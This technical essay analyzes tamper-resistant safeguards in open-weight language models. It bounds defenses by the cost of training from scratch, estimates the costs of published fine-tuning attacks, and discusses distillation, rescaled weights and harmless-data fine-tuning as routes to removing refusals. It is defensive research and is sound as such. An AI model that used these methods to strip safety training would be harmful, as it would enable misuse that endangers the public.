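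OpenAI asked outside experts to check its methods. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made 17 recommendations about the fine-tuning tests. OpenAI had limited the review to proposals that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

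## Training from scratch as the upper limit on resistance

In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker who had millions of dollars to spend but couldn't train an equally capable model from scratch. An attacker who could do that wouldn't need to remove any safeguards, because they could train a model without them. The cost of training from scratch is therefore the most that any defense can make an attacker pay. The attacks that researchers have tested cost a tiny fraction of that, and many attackers have cheaper options than pretraining.

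### Why no bound can exceed the from-scratch cost

One thing an attacker can do with released weights is ignore them. They can overwrite the weights with random numbers and repeat the pretraining, leaving out the safeguard. Write c(a) for the cost of an attack a, and C₀ for the from-scratch cost. If the attack family F includes this procedure, then

B ≤ lowest c(a) in F ≤ C₀.

The argument doesn't depend on how the defense works, so it applies to defenses that filter training data, simulate attacks or reshape the loss surface. A developer might be able to prove a larger B by leaving retraining out of F, but that B wouldn't reflect a real obstacle, because attackers aren't limited to F.

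C₀ is the attacker's cost, which may differ from what the developer spent. An attacker may lack the developer's data and engineers and will probably waste some computation on failed runs, but may not need an equally capable model. The compute measure that Henderson and colleagues use has a narrower baseline, the compute needed to train a randomly initialized model to a given performance on the harmful task alone. For an easy task such as sorting rude comments from polite ones, that could be close to zero. For expert help with a weapon, which takes broad knowledge and reasoning, it is probably close to the compute needed to train a full model.

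Three of the main proposals for tamper resistance leave out attackers who can spend C₀. Tamirisa and colleagues and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* both exclude anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the pretraining compute. Henderson and colleagues exclude these attackers only implicitly. They want the attacker to prefer starting from scratch, and their definition doesn't cover what the attacker does after that.

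The paper's discussion of export controls suggests why it might be enough for a defense to raise the cost of an attack to that of pretraining. The United States restricted exports of AI hardware in 2022. Such controls can obstruct pretraining, which needs a lot of specialized hardware, but they do little against someone who adapts weights that are already public. By 2023, an open-source project could run Llama models with billions of weights on a MacBook Pro. An attacker facing the cost of pretraining would need the kind of hardware that governments already try to control.

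### How far tested attacks fall below the limit

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to change the weights. This estimate leaves out some smaller computations. If an attack trains all the weights of the same model, the number of weights cancels out, and the ratio of the attack's computation to that of pretraining is the ratio of their token counts.

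The table applies this estimate to three attacks. The first is the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues, which trained the model with 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens, after 550 billion tokens of pretraining. The second is one of Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks on TAR, which used hazardous biology texts held out from the defense's training. It ran for 500 steps, with 64 samples per step and at most 256 tokens per sample. Meta pretrained the underlying Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. The third is Zloczower and colleagues' attack on Llama 2, which made three passes through 9,000 question-answer pairs. The table assumes 1,000 tokens per pair, which is probably generous, and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

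| Attack | Attack tokens | Attack operations | Pretraining operations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model, about 10,000 steps | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.055% |
| TAR, 500 steps | up to 8.2 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.00005% |
| Defended Llama 2, three passes | about 27 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.001% |

An attack's share of the from-scratch cost sets an upper limit on a model's resistance only if the attack succeeded. The filtered model withstood the 10,000-step attack, so that procedure would have to cost more than 0.055 percent of pretraining to succeed, though a faster procedure might need less. The attack on Llama 2 raised the harmfulness of the model defended with Vaccine to 0.393. If a developer considers 0.3 unacceptable, that model's resistance is at most about 0.001 percent of the from-scratch cost.

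Even the most demanding of these tests would have to be about 1,800 times longer to reach the limit, and the TAR attack would have to be 1.8 million times longer. Searching for good settings makes little difference, since 40 trials of the TAR attack would still use only about 0.002 percent of the pretraining computation.

These figures also show that the TAR study neither tested nor excluded a large group of attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues don't say how much of the pretraining compute counts as a significant fraction. If it is 1 percent, the threat model excludes only attackers who can train on at least 150 billion tokens, or about 9 million steps of the size used in the TAR attack. An attacker who can run 50,000 steps would then be well within the threat model, but the standard test had only 500 steps.

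Simulating longer attacks during training can't close this gap. TAR simulates 750 attacks in sequence for each subject. If each one were as long as pretraining, the defense would take as much compute as pretraining the model 750 times.

At the price and speed of the 10,000-step attack, which cost about $170, pretraining the filtered model would cost about $307,000. O'Brien and colleagues don't make clear whether the 17 hours used to calculate the $170 cover one run or all four. If they cover all four, one run cost about $43 and pretraining would cost about $77,000. In either case, pretraining would cost about 1,800 times as much as the attack.

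At the slower of these two speeds, the 500-step TAR attack would take about half an hour and cost $5. This fits the remark by Casper and colleagues that attacks of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although some would take longer. At the speed of the filtered-model attack, 3,000 steps would take about five hours on two processors and cost $51. The attacker could finish sooner by renting more processors, for roughly the same price.

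An attacker may also have to pay for harmful data, which can greatly raise the cost of an attack as a share of the cost of training from scratch. Suppose the attacker has to spend $200,000 to assemble texts on a subject that the developer filtered out, and needs them whether fine-tuning the released model or training a new one. Fine-tuning then costs about $200,170 in total and training from scratch about $507,000, so the attack costs 39 percent as much as starting over. Filtering would then have added a serious obstacle, even though the attack uses only 0.055 percent of the pretraining computation. If the attacker can download suitable texts for free, the share falls back to 0.055 percent.

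### Cheaper substitutes for pretraining

An attacker who finds one model too expensive to modify will look for the cheapest substitute that gives the same help. Let S be the cost of that substitute. If modifying the released model costs at least B, the attacker is only forced to spend the smaller of B and S, so raising B above S adds no protection. Training a model from scratch is one substitute, but rarely the cheapest.

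In discussing restrictions on access, Henderson and colleagues point out that one equally capable open model is enough to give malicious users an alternative. The same applies to tamper resistance. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model that takes 200,000 steps to train from scratch raises the number of steps an attack needs from 1,000 to 100,000. If another company has released a similar model whose safeguard fails after 300 steps, the attacker can use that model and needs only 300 steps.

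How much protection a defense adds therefore depends on how far the model is ahead of its open rivals. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, but those estimates don't measure the gap between the leading open model and its nearest open rival. If that gap is three months, then even if the leading model were perfectly protected, an attacker could settle for a rival about three months behind in ability.

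If only the newest models can help with a particular task, a strong defense on the leading open model could delay misuse until a rival catches up. The delay would last longer if rivals also adopted strong defenses, but every developer of a comparable open model would have to do so, and a single company can't bring that about by improving its own model.

General benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to which models are substitutes. A rival model with similar average scores may be much weaker in virology, and its developer may have filtered the same texts from its training data. To estimate S, an evaluator would have to attack each rival's safeguards and then measure the harmful ability itself.

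An attacker can also distill the released model by collecting its answers to ordinary questions, leaving out the refusals, and training a different model to imitate the rest. This student model starts from other weights, so it lacks the features of the original weights that slow down training, such as SpecDef's inflated singular values. The attacker can then fine-tune the student on harmful data without overcoming the original defense.

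Distillation is less effective at recovering knowledge that a model lacks. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, students mostly failed to learn abilities that their teachers' outputs didn't reveal, so a student of a filtered model wouldn't learn the biology that its teacher lacks. Distillation is a greater threat to defenses that leave a capable model's outputs intact and rely on its weights being hard to train.

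The cost of distillation depends on the student model. Starting from random weights can take a large part of the cost of a normal pretraining run, whereas starting from an existing open model may cost far less. The attacker might also use UNDO's method, partly overwriting the defended weights with noise and then repairing them with the original model as the teacher. It is an open question whether this would remove a defense before it removed the useful abilities. Casper and colleagues list distillation among several modifications that are known to weaken safety but that researchers had not yet studied as attacks on tamper-resistant models.

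If a model lacks only certain facts, an attacker can put them in the prompt. By the same kind of estimate as above, a model with 6.9 billion weights needs about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations to read a passage of 2,000 tokens. The 10,000-step attack takes over 400,000 times as much computation. The attacker has to repeat the reading computation for each new passage, but the effort of finding the right passage matters more.

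A model with web search could do some of that searching itself. Human experts find answers in their own field more easily than non-experts, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models. This would put filtered models at a disadvantage. They knew of no direct test in large models. Such a test would show how well search substitutes for knowledge in the weights. If a filtered model with search tools worked almost as well as an unfiltered one, the cost of relearning the subject by fine-tuning would hardly matter.

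### The limit falls over time

The cost of training a model from scratch to a given level of ability is the number of operations needed multiplied by the price per operation. Better training methods reduce the number of operations, and better hardware reduces the price of each. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so a cost bound has to be judged against the prices and methods of later years as well as those at release.

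Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability halves every year and the price of an operation falls by 25 percent a year. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A model that costs $307,000 to train from scratch today would cost about $115,000 after one year, $43,000 after two and $16,000 after three.

Suppose also that its developer has proved that removing the safeguard takes $50,000 worth of computation at today's prices. Cheaper hardware reduces that cost to about $28,000 after two years and $21,000 after three. By the third year, training from scratch is cheaper than the attack. The proof is still correct, because the attack takes as many operations as before, but a sensible attacker would now pay the lower cost of training from scratch.

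Hardware progress alone wouldn't cause this crossover, because cheaper operations reduce the cost of fine-tuning and pretraining by the same factor, leaving the attack's share of the from-scratch cost unchanged. That share changes when one kind of training improves faster than the other. More efficient pretraining lowers the limit toward the bound, while a more efficient fine-tuning method can make an attack cost less than the bound if the method was outside the attack family that the proof covered.

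As training from scratch gets cheaper, less harm can be blamed on a failed safeguard. Once anyone with $16,000 can train an equally capable model, the older release adds little to what attackers can do, whether or not its safeguard still works. But the public may be in more danger than before, because more people can afford to train such a model.

The newest models are a partial exception. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that techniques such as storing weights at lower precision made it possible to adapt even the largest models on ordinary hardware. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes today's largest open models as needing substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Size can therefore keep out some attackers for a while without any special defense, though this barrier weakens as hardware improves.

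### Full retraining as a yardstick in a risk framework

Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, developed the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The framework describes tamper-resistant fine-tuning as intended to make removing a safeguard require an effort "more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning". It cites the papers that introduced TAR, RepNoise and MLAC as examples of work toward this goal. It also repeats the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s judgment that the approach is promising but has so far been hard to make robust.

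This is a reasonable ambition, since full retraining is the most that a defense could require of an attacker, but it is too vague to be a standard that a model could pass or fail. Pretraining the Llama 3 model with batches the size of those in the TAR attack would take about 916 million steps. If "a few" steps means ten, the halfway point between that and pretraining is about 458 million steps on a linear scale but only about 96,000 on a logarithmic one. A safeguard could therefore meet the description if an attack took 50 percent as many steps as pretraining, or only 0.01 percent, depending on the scale.

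Tse and colleagues base release decisions on three zones rather than on the yardstick. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the original and for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned for harm. Its developer can then release the weights in full, and that decision doesn't depend on tamper resistance. In the yellow zone, the developer should add protections and consider a staged or restricted release. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

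Tamper resistance matters most in the yellow zone, because the remaining risk there depends partly on how long safety training survives. The framework recommends treating estimates of that risk as more uncertain for open weights than for models behind a controlled interface. It doesn't specify what percentage of the retraining cost would justify moving a model from restricted to full release. This omission is probably wise, given how quickly most published defenses have failed in independent tests. A numerical threshold would encourage developers to report the cost of whichever attack made their model look strongest.

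The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single computer node, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose money, expertise and computing power are comparable to an AI developer's. Most definitions of tamper resistance leave out the last group, but the framework recommends judging a model's dangerous abilities by what this group could extract through fine-tuning. Such an actor could nearly afford to train a model from scratch, so a safeguard would do little to lower the assessed risk. The safeguard could still slow down less capable groups, at least until someone shares a modified copy.

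Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing each release with existing tools and closed models to find out how much risk it adds. This comparison is directly relevant to the retraining yardstick, although the framework presents the two separately. If an attacker can already get the same help from another model for $50, a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove adds at most $50 to the attacker's costs. An evaluator who compared the cost of removing the safeguard only with the cost of full retraining would miss this.

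Such comparisons can miss a gradual rise in risk over a series of releases, as Wallace and colleagues warned in their study of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically check whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate release threshold. For a safeguard with a stated cost bound, developers could also re-estimate the costs of training from scratch and of the cheapest substitute at the same time.

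## Whether a cost bound can work like a privacy budget

A statistics office that uses differential privacy can add up the ε of everything it has published about the same people and stop publishing when the total reaches a limit. Suppose a developer could prove that removing a model's safeguard takes more than 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). A company that fine-tunes the model on its own documents would want to know how much of that protection remains, and so would the next company to build on the result.

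### An accounting rule

None of the papers discussed so far gives a rule for this, but their definitions are close enough to build one. Any claim below without a named source is original reasoning, not a published result.

Let F be a family of modifications, and let c(a) be the cost of modification a. Call a model B-resistant if no modification in F that costs B or less makes it harmful, meaning that its harmfulness rises above the developer's threshold φ. The rule needs two assumptions. People can chain modifications, so if two of them are in F, doing one after the other is also in F. And costs add, so the chain costs no more than its parts together. Then:

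if M is B-resistant and someone changes it at a cost of b ≤ B, the changed model is (B − b)-resistant.

To see why, suppose the changed model were not (B − b)-resistant. Then some attack costing at most B − b would make it harmful. An attacker could start from M, make the same change and run that attack. This chain would be in F, cost at most b + (B − b) = B, and make M harmful. That contradicts the assumption that M is B-resistant.

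If B is 1,000 GPU-hours and a company uses 50 GPU-hours to fine-tune the model on customer service records, the resulting model is 950-resistant. If a second company fine-tunes that model for another 200 GPU-hours, its version is 750-resistant. Neither company has to test the safeguard or know how it works.

Drivers can reason the same way. Someone who is at least 1,000 kilometers from the nearest border and drives 50 kilometers in any direction is still at least 950 kilometers from any border. Resistance is likewise the distance to the nearest harmful model, measured in cost. The rule isn't specific to AI. It holds for any property and any cost that adds up, so all the difficulty is in establishing B.

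The company's fine-tuning wouldn't help against an attacker even if it happened to move the model further from the nearest harmful one, because the attacker can go back to the original download at almost no cost. For the same reason, adding safety training to the company's own copy doesn't make an attack more expensive.

The assumption about chaining can easily fail because many resistance claims cover only fine-tuning on harmful data. Such claims don't cover fine-tuning on customer service records, so the rule doesn't apply there, and the company could end up with a harmful model even though the developer's claim was true. An early version of TAR had a similar weakness to attacks that used harmless and hazardous text in separate stages.

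Limits on lost ability can also make the rule fail. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if it lowers a model's general knowledge score by 10 percent or less. If the company's fine-tuning lowers the score by 8 percent and an attacker then lowers it by another 9 percent, the attack counts against the company's model. But the two steps together don't count as an attack on the original model, because they lower its score by about 16 percent. An evaluator who wanted to use the rule would have to set a fixed minimum score instead.

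A guarantee that holds only on average raises another problem. The hitting time that Rosati and colleagues define averages over the random choices in an attack, such as the order of the training data. Such a guarantee would carry over to the company's model only on average over the ways its fine-tuning could have turned out, so it might not hold for the one model the company has.

### Harmless fine-tuning as a test of the rule

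By the same rule, if a change that costs b makes a model harmful, B was less than b. Harmless fine-tuning is a good test because it is cheap and common, and the people doing it aren't looking for weaknesses.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training on ordinary, widely used datasets made models less safe, though less so than training on harmful data did. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes harmless data as a possible means of attack, since it would pass a company's screening of customers' training data for harmful examples.

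In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They did this to each model as released and to two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. They then used an automatic judge to measure how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. The figures are averages over two runs.

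| Model | Unsafe answers before (%) | Unsafe answers after (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
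| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 68.7 |

The fine-tuning went through the 100 examples five times in batches of 20, or 25 steps. Even if every example were 1,000 tokens long, this would take one GPU about four minutes at the speed of the 10,000-step attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models and cost about 30 cents. So even a developer who accepted unsafe answers half the time would have to set B below four GPU-minutes for all six models. A company planning a 50-hour fine-tune would use more than 700 times that much GPU time and would not be covered by the rule's guarantee.

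The Qwen results are more convincing because the Qwen models lost only 4 to 7 percent of their MMLU scores. The Llama models lost 20 to 25 percent, so under a 10 percent limit on lost ability, their collapse wouldn't count as a successful attack.

All six models had ordinary safety training, so these results don't give a value of B for models with tamper-resistant defenses. The evidence on those is mixed. In earlier tests, 100 harmless examples undid most of RepNoise, while filtered models still had low biosecurity scores after training on Wikipedia. Hossain and colleagues also tested a defense called CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal activity distinct for harmful and harmless requests. After harmless fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious attacks, it was 0.85 with or without CRL. A company could perhaps keep accounts for a family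 that contains only harmless changes, but it couldn't learn from them what an attacker could do with its model.

Cost is also a crude measure of how much protection a change uses up. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on the same 100 examples, the models gave unsafe answers 2 to 25 percent of the time with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and 60 to 86 percent of the time with full fine-tuning. The two methods cost about the same, so the rule treats them alike. LoRA's advantage shrank with more data, and after training on 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama models gave unsafe answers 31 to 59 percent of the time. Even when Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with the models' safety training, full fine-tuning on them led to unsafe answers more than half the time.

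A better accounting system would deduct the protection each change actually removes. But that would require measuring the resistance of every new version, which the rule was meant to avoid.

Restoring lost refusals took few examples. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The researchers also copied the final layer's activity at the start of each answer from a safety-trained model into its fine-tuned version. This restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing, so the fine-tuned model had evidently kept most of what it needed to recognize a harmful request.

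Lost privacy can't be restored this way, because a statistics office can't make people forget what it published. But repairing a safeguard only helps someone who wants it back, such as a company that lost it by accident, while an attacker keeps the unrepaired copy.

### Who spends the budget

*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) describes a standard setting in which a trusted data holder stands between the private data and the people who want to analyze it. The data holder decides how much ε to spend on each answer and can refuse further questions. A developer who publishes weights has no such control. Hossain and colleagues point out that people redistribute and adapt open models without oversight, so a developer can't enforce a defense during later training. Zloczower and colleagues write that the attacker chooses the training budget after release. B is therefore a prediction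 that nobody will spend that much, not a limit the developer can enforce.

The prediction has to cover the total compute that everyone uses. Suppose ten strangers each train the model for 100 GPU-hours and pass the weights on to the next. Under the rule, the guarantee falls from 1,000 GPU-hours to 900 after the first stranger and to zero after the tenth, although each used only a tenth of B.

A single attacker can also pay the whole cost and publish the result. At $5 per GPU-hour, the price used for the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, 1,000 GPU-hours cost $5,000. If 10,000 people then download the harmful version, that is 50 cents per user, all of it paid by the attacker. Sharing attack code without a finished model can also help other attackers. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that bad actors could copy the code researchers publish to demonstrate attacks,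 instead of paying to find an attack that works.

Publishing a harmful version of a model adds a new modification to F, "replace the weights with this file", which requires only a download. Every model's resistance then falls to almost nothing, even if the original proof was sound. Differential privacy doesn't have this problem because its guarantee already accounts for analysts sharing their results.

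A developer should therefore compare B with the budget of the richest attacker who might share the result, not that of a typical attacker. A high B still helps because it delays the first harmful copy, and because attackers who want to keep their plans secret may prefer to pay for their own. Websites can also take down harmful copies, but not the ones people have already saved.

### Several releases at once

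Two statistics that are harmless separately can reveal private information when combined. Vadhan gives the example of asking how many people in a dataset have some sensitive trait, and then how many have it and are not 84-year-old jazz saxophonists. If the exact answers are 412 and 411, and the dataset contains only one 84-year-old jazz saxophonist, anyone can work out that this person has the trait.

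The composition theorem limits what the two releases reveal together to the sum of their parameters. For a large number of releases, k, a more refined theorem gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of k rather than k, but δ is slightly larger. The total grows more slowly because some outputs make it look more likely that a person's record is in the data and others less likely, so their effects partly cancel. A version of this theorem holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

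The accounting rule covers a series of changes to one model, but not an attack that combines two models. An artificial example shows that no similar theorem for two models can rely only on their separate values of B. Suppose a developer releases two small, safe models, each with an unused file attached. The first file is a random string of bits, as long as the weights of some harmful model. The second has a 1 wherever the random string and the harmful weights differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Each file on its own is random, so it doesn't help an attacker, and making either model harmful could cost as much as training a harmful model from scratch. But someone who has both files can compare them and recover the harmful weights in seconds.

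No developer would do this deliberately, but real models can complement each other in less extreme ways. One model might reason well but lack knowledge of virology, and a weaker model could supply that knowledge in the first model's prompt. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models did well on biology questions when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. The second model may also come from a different company, possibly years later, so a developer can't prevent the combination by being careful with its own releases.

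### A proved number and an estimated one

A data holder can calculate ε before publishing anything. In the earlier example of an average age, ε was the most that one record could move the average, divided by the scale of the noise. Nobody has to attack the published average to check ε, and faster computers won't change it.

Values of B, by contrast, have so far come mostly from attacks that failed or took a long time, and those can't establish a lower bound. Any error in B also makes the calculated remaining budget wrong. The scrubbed BERT-tiny model took 280 steps to recover its lost ability with its original weights, but only 25 after someone rescaled them. An evaluator who had tested only the original weights might have set B at about 280 steps, subtracted 50 for a harmless fine-tune and reported that 230 were left. The model's resistance was actually below 25 steps, so the 50-step fine-tune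 would have left it with no guarantee.

The unit isn't stable either, because a GPU-hour buys more computation on a newer processor and the price of an operation falls over time.

Differential privacy also weakens gradually as ε increases. In the insurance example, a total of ε = 1 capped the chance of a raise at about 27 percent. If the data holder exceeds that total and reaches 1.2, the cap rises to about 33 percent. A single value of B sets no limit on what attacks larger than B can achieve. A model that is safe against every attack of 1,000 GPU-hours might answer either 21 percent or 90 percent of harmful requests after an attack of 1,001 GPU-hours.

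Differential privacy with a δ above zero also stops giving any guarantee once a group is large enough, but a data holder can calculate exactly where this happens. Vadhan shows that for a group of k people, ε grows to kε and δ grows to at most k · e^(kε) · δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, the bound on the group's δ passes 1 when the group reaches 22 people, and the inequality then rules nothing out.

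### Reporting a curve

Let H(b) be the highest harmfulness that any attack in F can produce at a cost of b or less. B-resistance requires only that H(B) ≤ φ, so its guarantee stops at B. A developer could avoid this cutoff by guaranteeing an upper limit on H(b) at every cost b.

The accounting rule extends to curves. If someone changes the model at cost b, a further attack of cost x can raise its harmfulness to at most H(b + x), because the change and the attack together form one attack on the original model. Suppose H is 0.20 at 1,000 GPU-hours and 0.21 at 1,050. After a 50-hour fine-tune, an attacker with another 1,000 hours can reach at most 0.21. The single bound of B = 1,000 would give no limit here, since only 950 hours of it would be left.

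People with different standards could also use the same curve. Someone who needs harmfulness to stay at or below 0.10 can rely on the model up to 500 hours, and someone who accepts 0.40 can rely on it up to 2,000.

The closest equivalent of ε would be a limit on the slope, the amount by which each GPU-hour can raise worst-case harmfulness. If the limit were 0.0002, 1,000 hours could add at most 0.2, and GPU-hours used by different people would add up much as privacy losses do. Ordinary safety training is far from meeting such a limit. In the worst case that Guo and colleagues measured, unsafe answers went from 0 to 85.7 percent in roughly four minutes of computation. A limit loose enough to allow this would let harmfulness reach the top of the scale within five minutes.

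Measured cost curves, like those of Zloczower and colleagues, can't serve as guarantees, because each one follows a particular attack and the worst-case curve may be far above it. They are especially unreliable at low costs. Each run by Zloczower and colleagues had 3,375 steps, and the step size rose gradually over the first 337. A model saved at step 300 would come from an attack that had not yet reached its full step size, and an attacker who planned to stop there could use those steps better. The researchers acknowledge this. To estimate H properly, a tester would have to search for the best attack at each cost separately. With 40 trials per search, as in *TamperBench*, ten points on the curve would take 400 runs for each type of attack on each model.

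A curve also doesn't account for sharing. If one attacker spends 2,000 hours and publishes a model with a harmfulness of 0.40, everyone else can reach 0.40 by downloading it.

### Privacy against limited observers

Privacy researchers have also studied guarantees that hold only against adversaries with limited resources. In 2009, Mironov, Pandey and colleagues, in *Computational Differential Privacy*, proposed definitions that protect people only from efficient observers. One of them keeps the usual inequality but replaces arbitrary sets of outputs with tests that an efficient program can run. For any such test T, and any datasets D and D′ that differ by one record,

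Pr[T(A(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(A(D′)) = 1] + δ.

"Efficient" means that the program's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, such as the length of an encryption key. δ must shrink faster than one divided by any such power. It can't be zero, because the definition would then reduce to ordinary differential privacy. Checking whether an output equals one particular value is an efficient test, so the inequality would hold for every single output, and summing it over any set of outputs gives the original definition.

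Vadhan's version states a maximum size s for the tests, which makes it easy to compare with B-resistance. Suppose the guarantee holds against all tests of size up to s, and someone applies a function g of size b to the output. Any test of size s − b on the result, combined with g, is a test of size s on the original output, so the processed output is still protected against tests of size up to s − b. This is the same as the accounting rule, and the proof is nearly the same.

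The difference is in the size of the bounds. Suppose s is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸ operations. A computation of 10²⁷ operations would use less than one part in a hundred billion of it. More generally, s grows faster than any fixed power of the security parameter, while a chain of two efficient computations is still efficient. The guarantee is therefore closed under all efficient post-processing, and in practice nobody has to track the total computation. By contrast, with B = 1,000 GPU-hours, two changes of 600 GPU-hours each together exceed the bound and exhaust the guarantee, although each is within B on its own.

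Computational differential privacy is provable because it rests on cryptography. Suppose several hospitals want to publish a noisy statistic about all their patients without showing one another their records. Vadhan's tutorial presents a theorem that they can do this as accurately as a trusted data holder could, if oblivious transfer exists. Oblivious transfer is a basic cryptographic tool that lets someone receive one of several messages without the sender learning which. An efficient program with only one hospital's records and the published statistic could convincingly imitate everything that hospital sees during the process. If an efficient test could extract more information about another hospital's patients from the real process than from the imitation, it could tell the two apart, and that would break the cryptography.

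The argument covers attacks nobody has thought of, because it turns any successful attack into a way of breaking the cryptography. The hardness of the underlying problem is still an assumption and could be false. But it is a precise assumption about a general problem, so people can test it without referring to any particular hospital or dataset.

The weaker guarantee allows much more accurate results when many parties hold the data. If 10,000 people each keep their own record and want to estimate what share of them have some trait, the error is about 0.02 percentage points with ε = 0.5, ignoring constant factors. Under ordinary differential privacy, the error is about one percentage point.

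These gains depend on cryptography. *Separating Key Agreement and Computational Differential Privacy* (2023) shows that with two parties and no cryptography, nothing does better than ordinary differential privacy. According to *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021), computational and ordinary differential privacy seem much closer in power when a single trusted party holds all the data. The one known exception in that setting relied on unnatural cryptographic assumptions.

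**A similar definition for models.** Another of the 2009 definitions requires that no efficient program can distinguish the procedure's output from that of a procedure that really is differentially private. A developer could similarly aim for a model that no attacker with a budget of B can distinguish from one that never learned the dangerous subject. This comparison would remain meaningful even if the attacker replaced all the weights, because that would work equally well on both models. Henderson and colleagues have a similar aim, that released weights should give an attacker no head start.

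But hiding the knowledge this well would bring little benefit. *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that if an efficient program can measure an output's usefulness, the truly private procedure must be almost as useful as the one that imitates it. By the same reasoning, a model that never learned the subject would do about as well as the defended one on every task someone could check within the budget. The developer might as well release that model, unless it is too expensive to train.

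**Why safeguards lack such a proof.** Nobody has shown that a quick way to remove a safeguard would also solve a recognized hard problem. An encrypted file can be useless to anyone without the key, but an open-weight model has to work for everyone who downloads it, and preferably remain trainable. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests cryptographic methods to prevent unauthorized changes to weights. These could help a developer who controls the hardware or the keys, but a user can copy ordinary open weights into a program that doesn't require authorization.

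Cryptography has a similar sharing problem. The definitions by Mironov and colleagues give the adversary an "advice string", which can be any reasonably short information prepared in advance, so they allow for published attack tools. They don't allow for someone recovering the secret key used in one release and publishing it. Cryptographers deal with that by choosing keys so long that recovering even one is infeasible. Making a key slightly longer adds little work for honest users and can multiply the attacker's work many times.

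A model developer can't do the same, because B can never exceed the cost of training an equally capable model from scratch. At least one organization, the developer, has already paid roughly that much.
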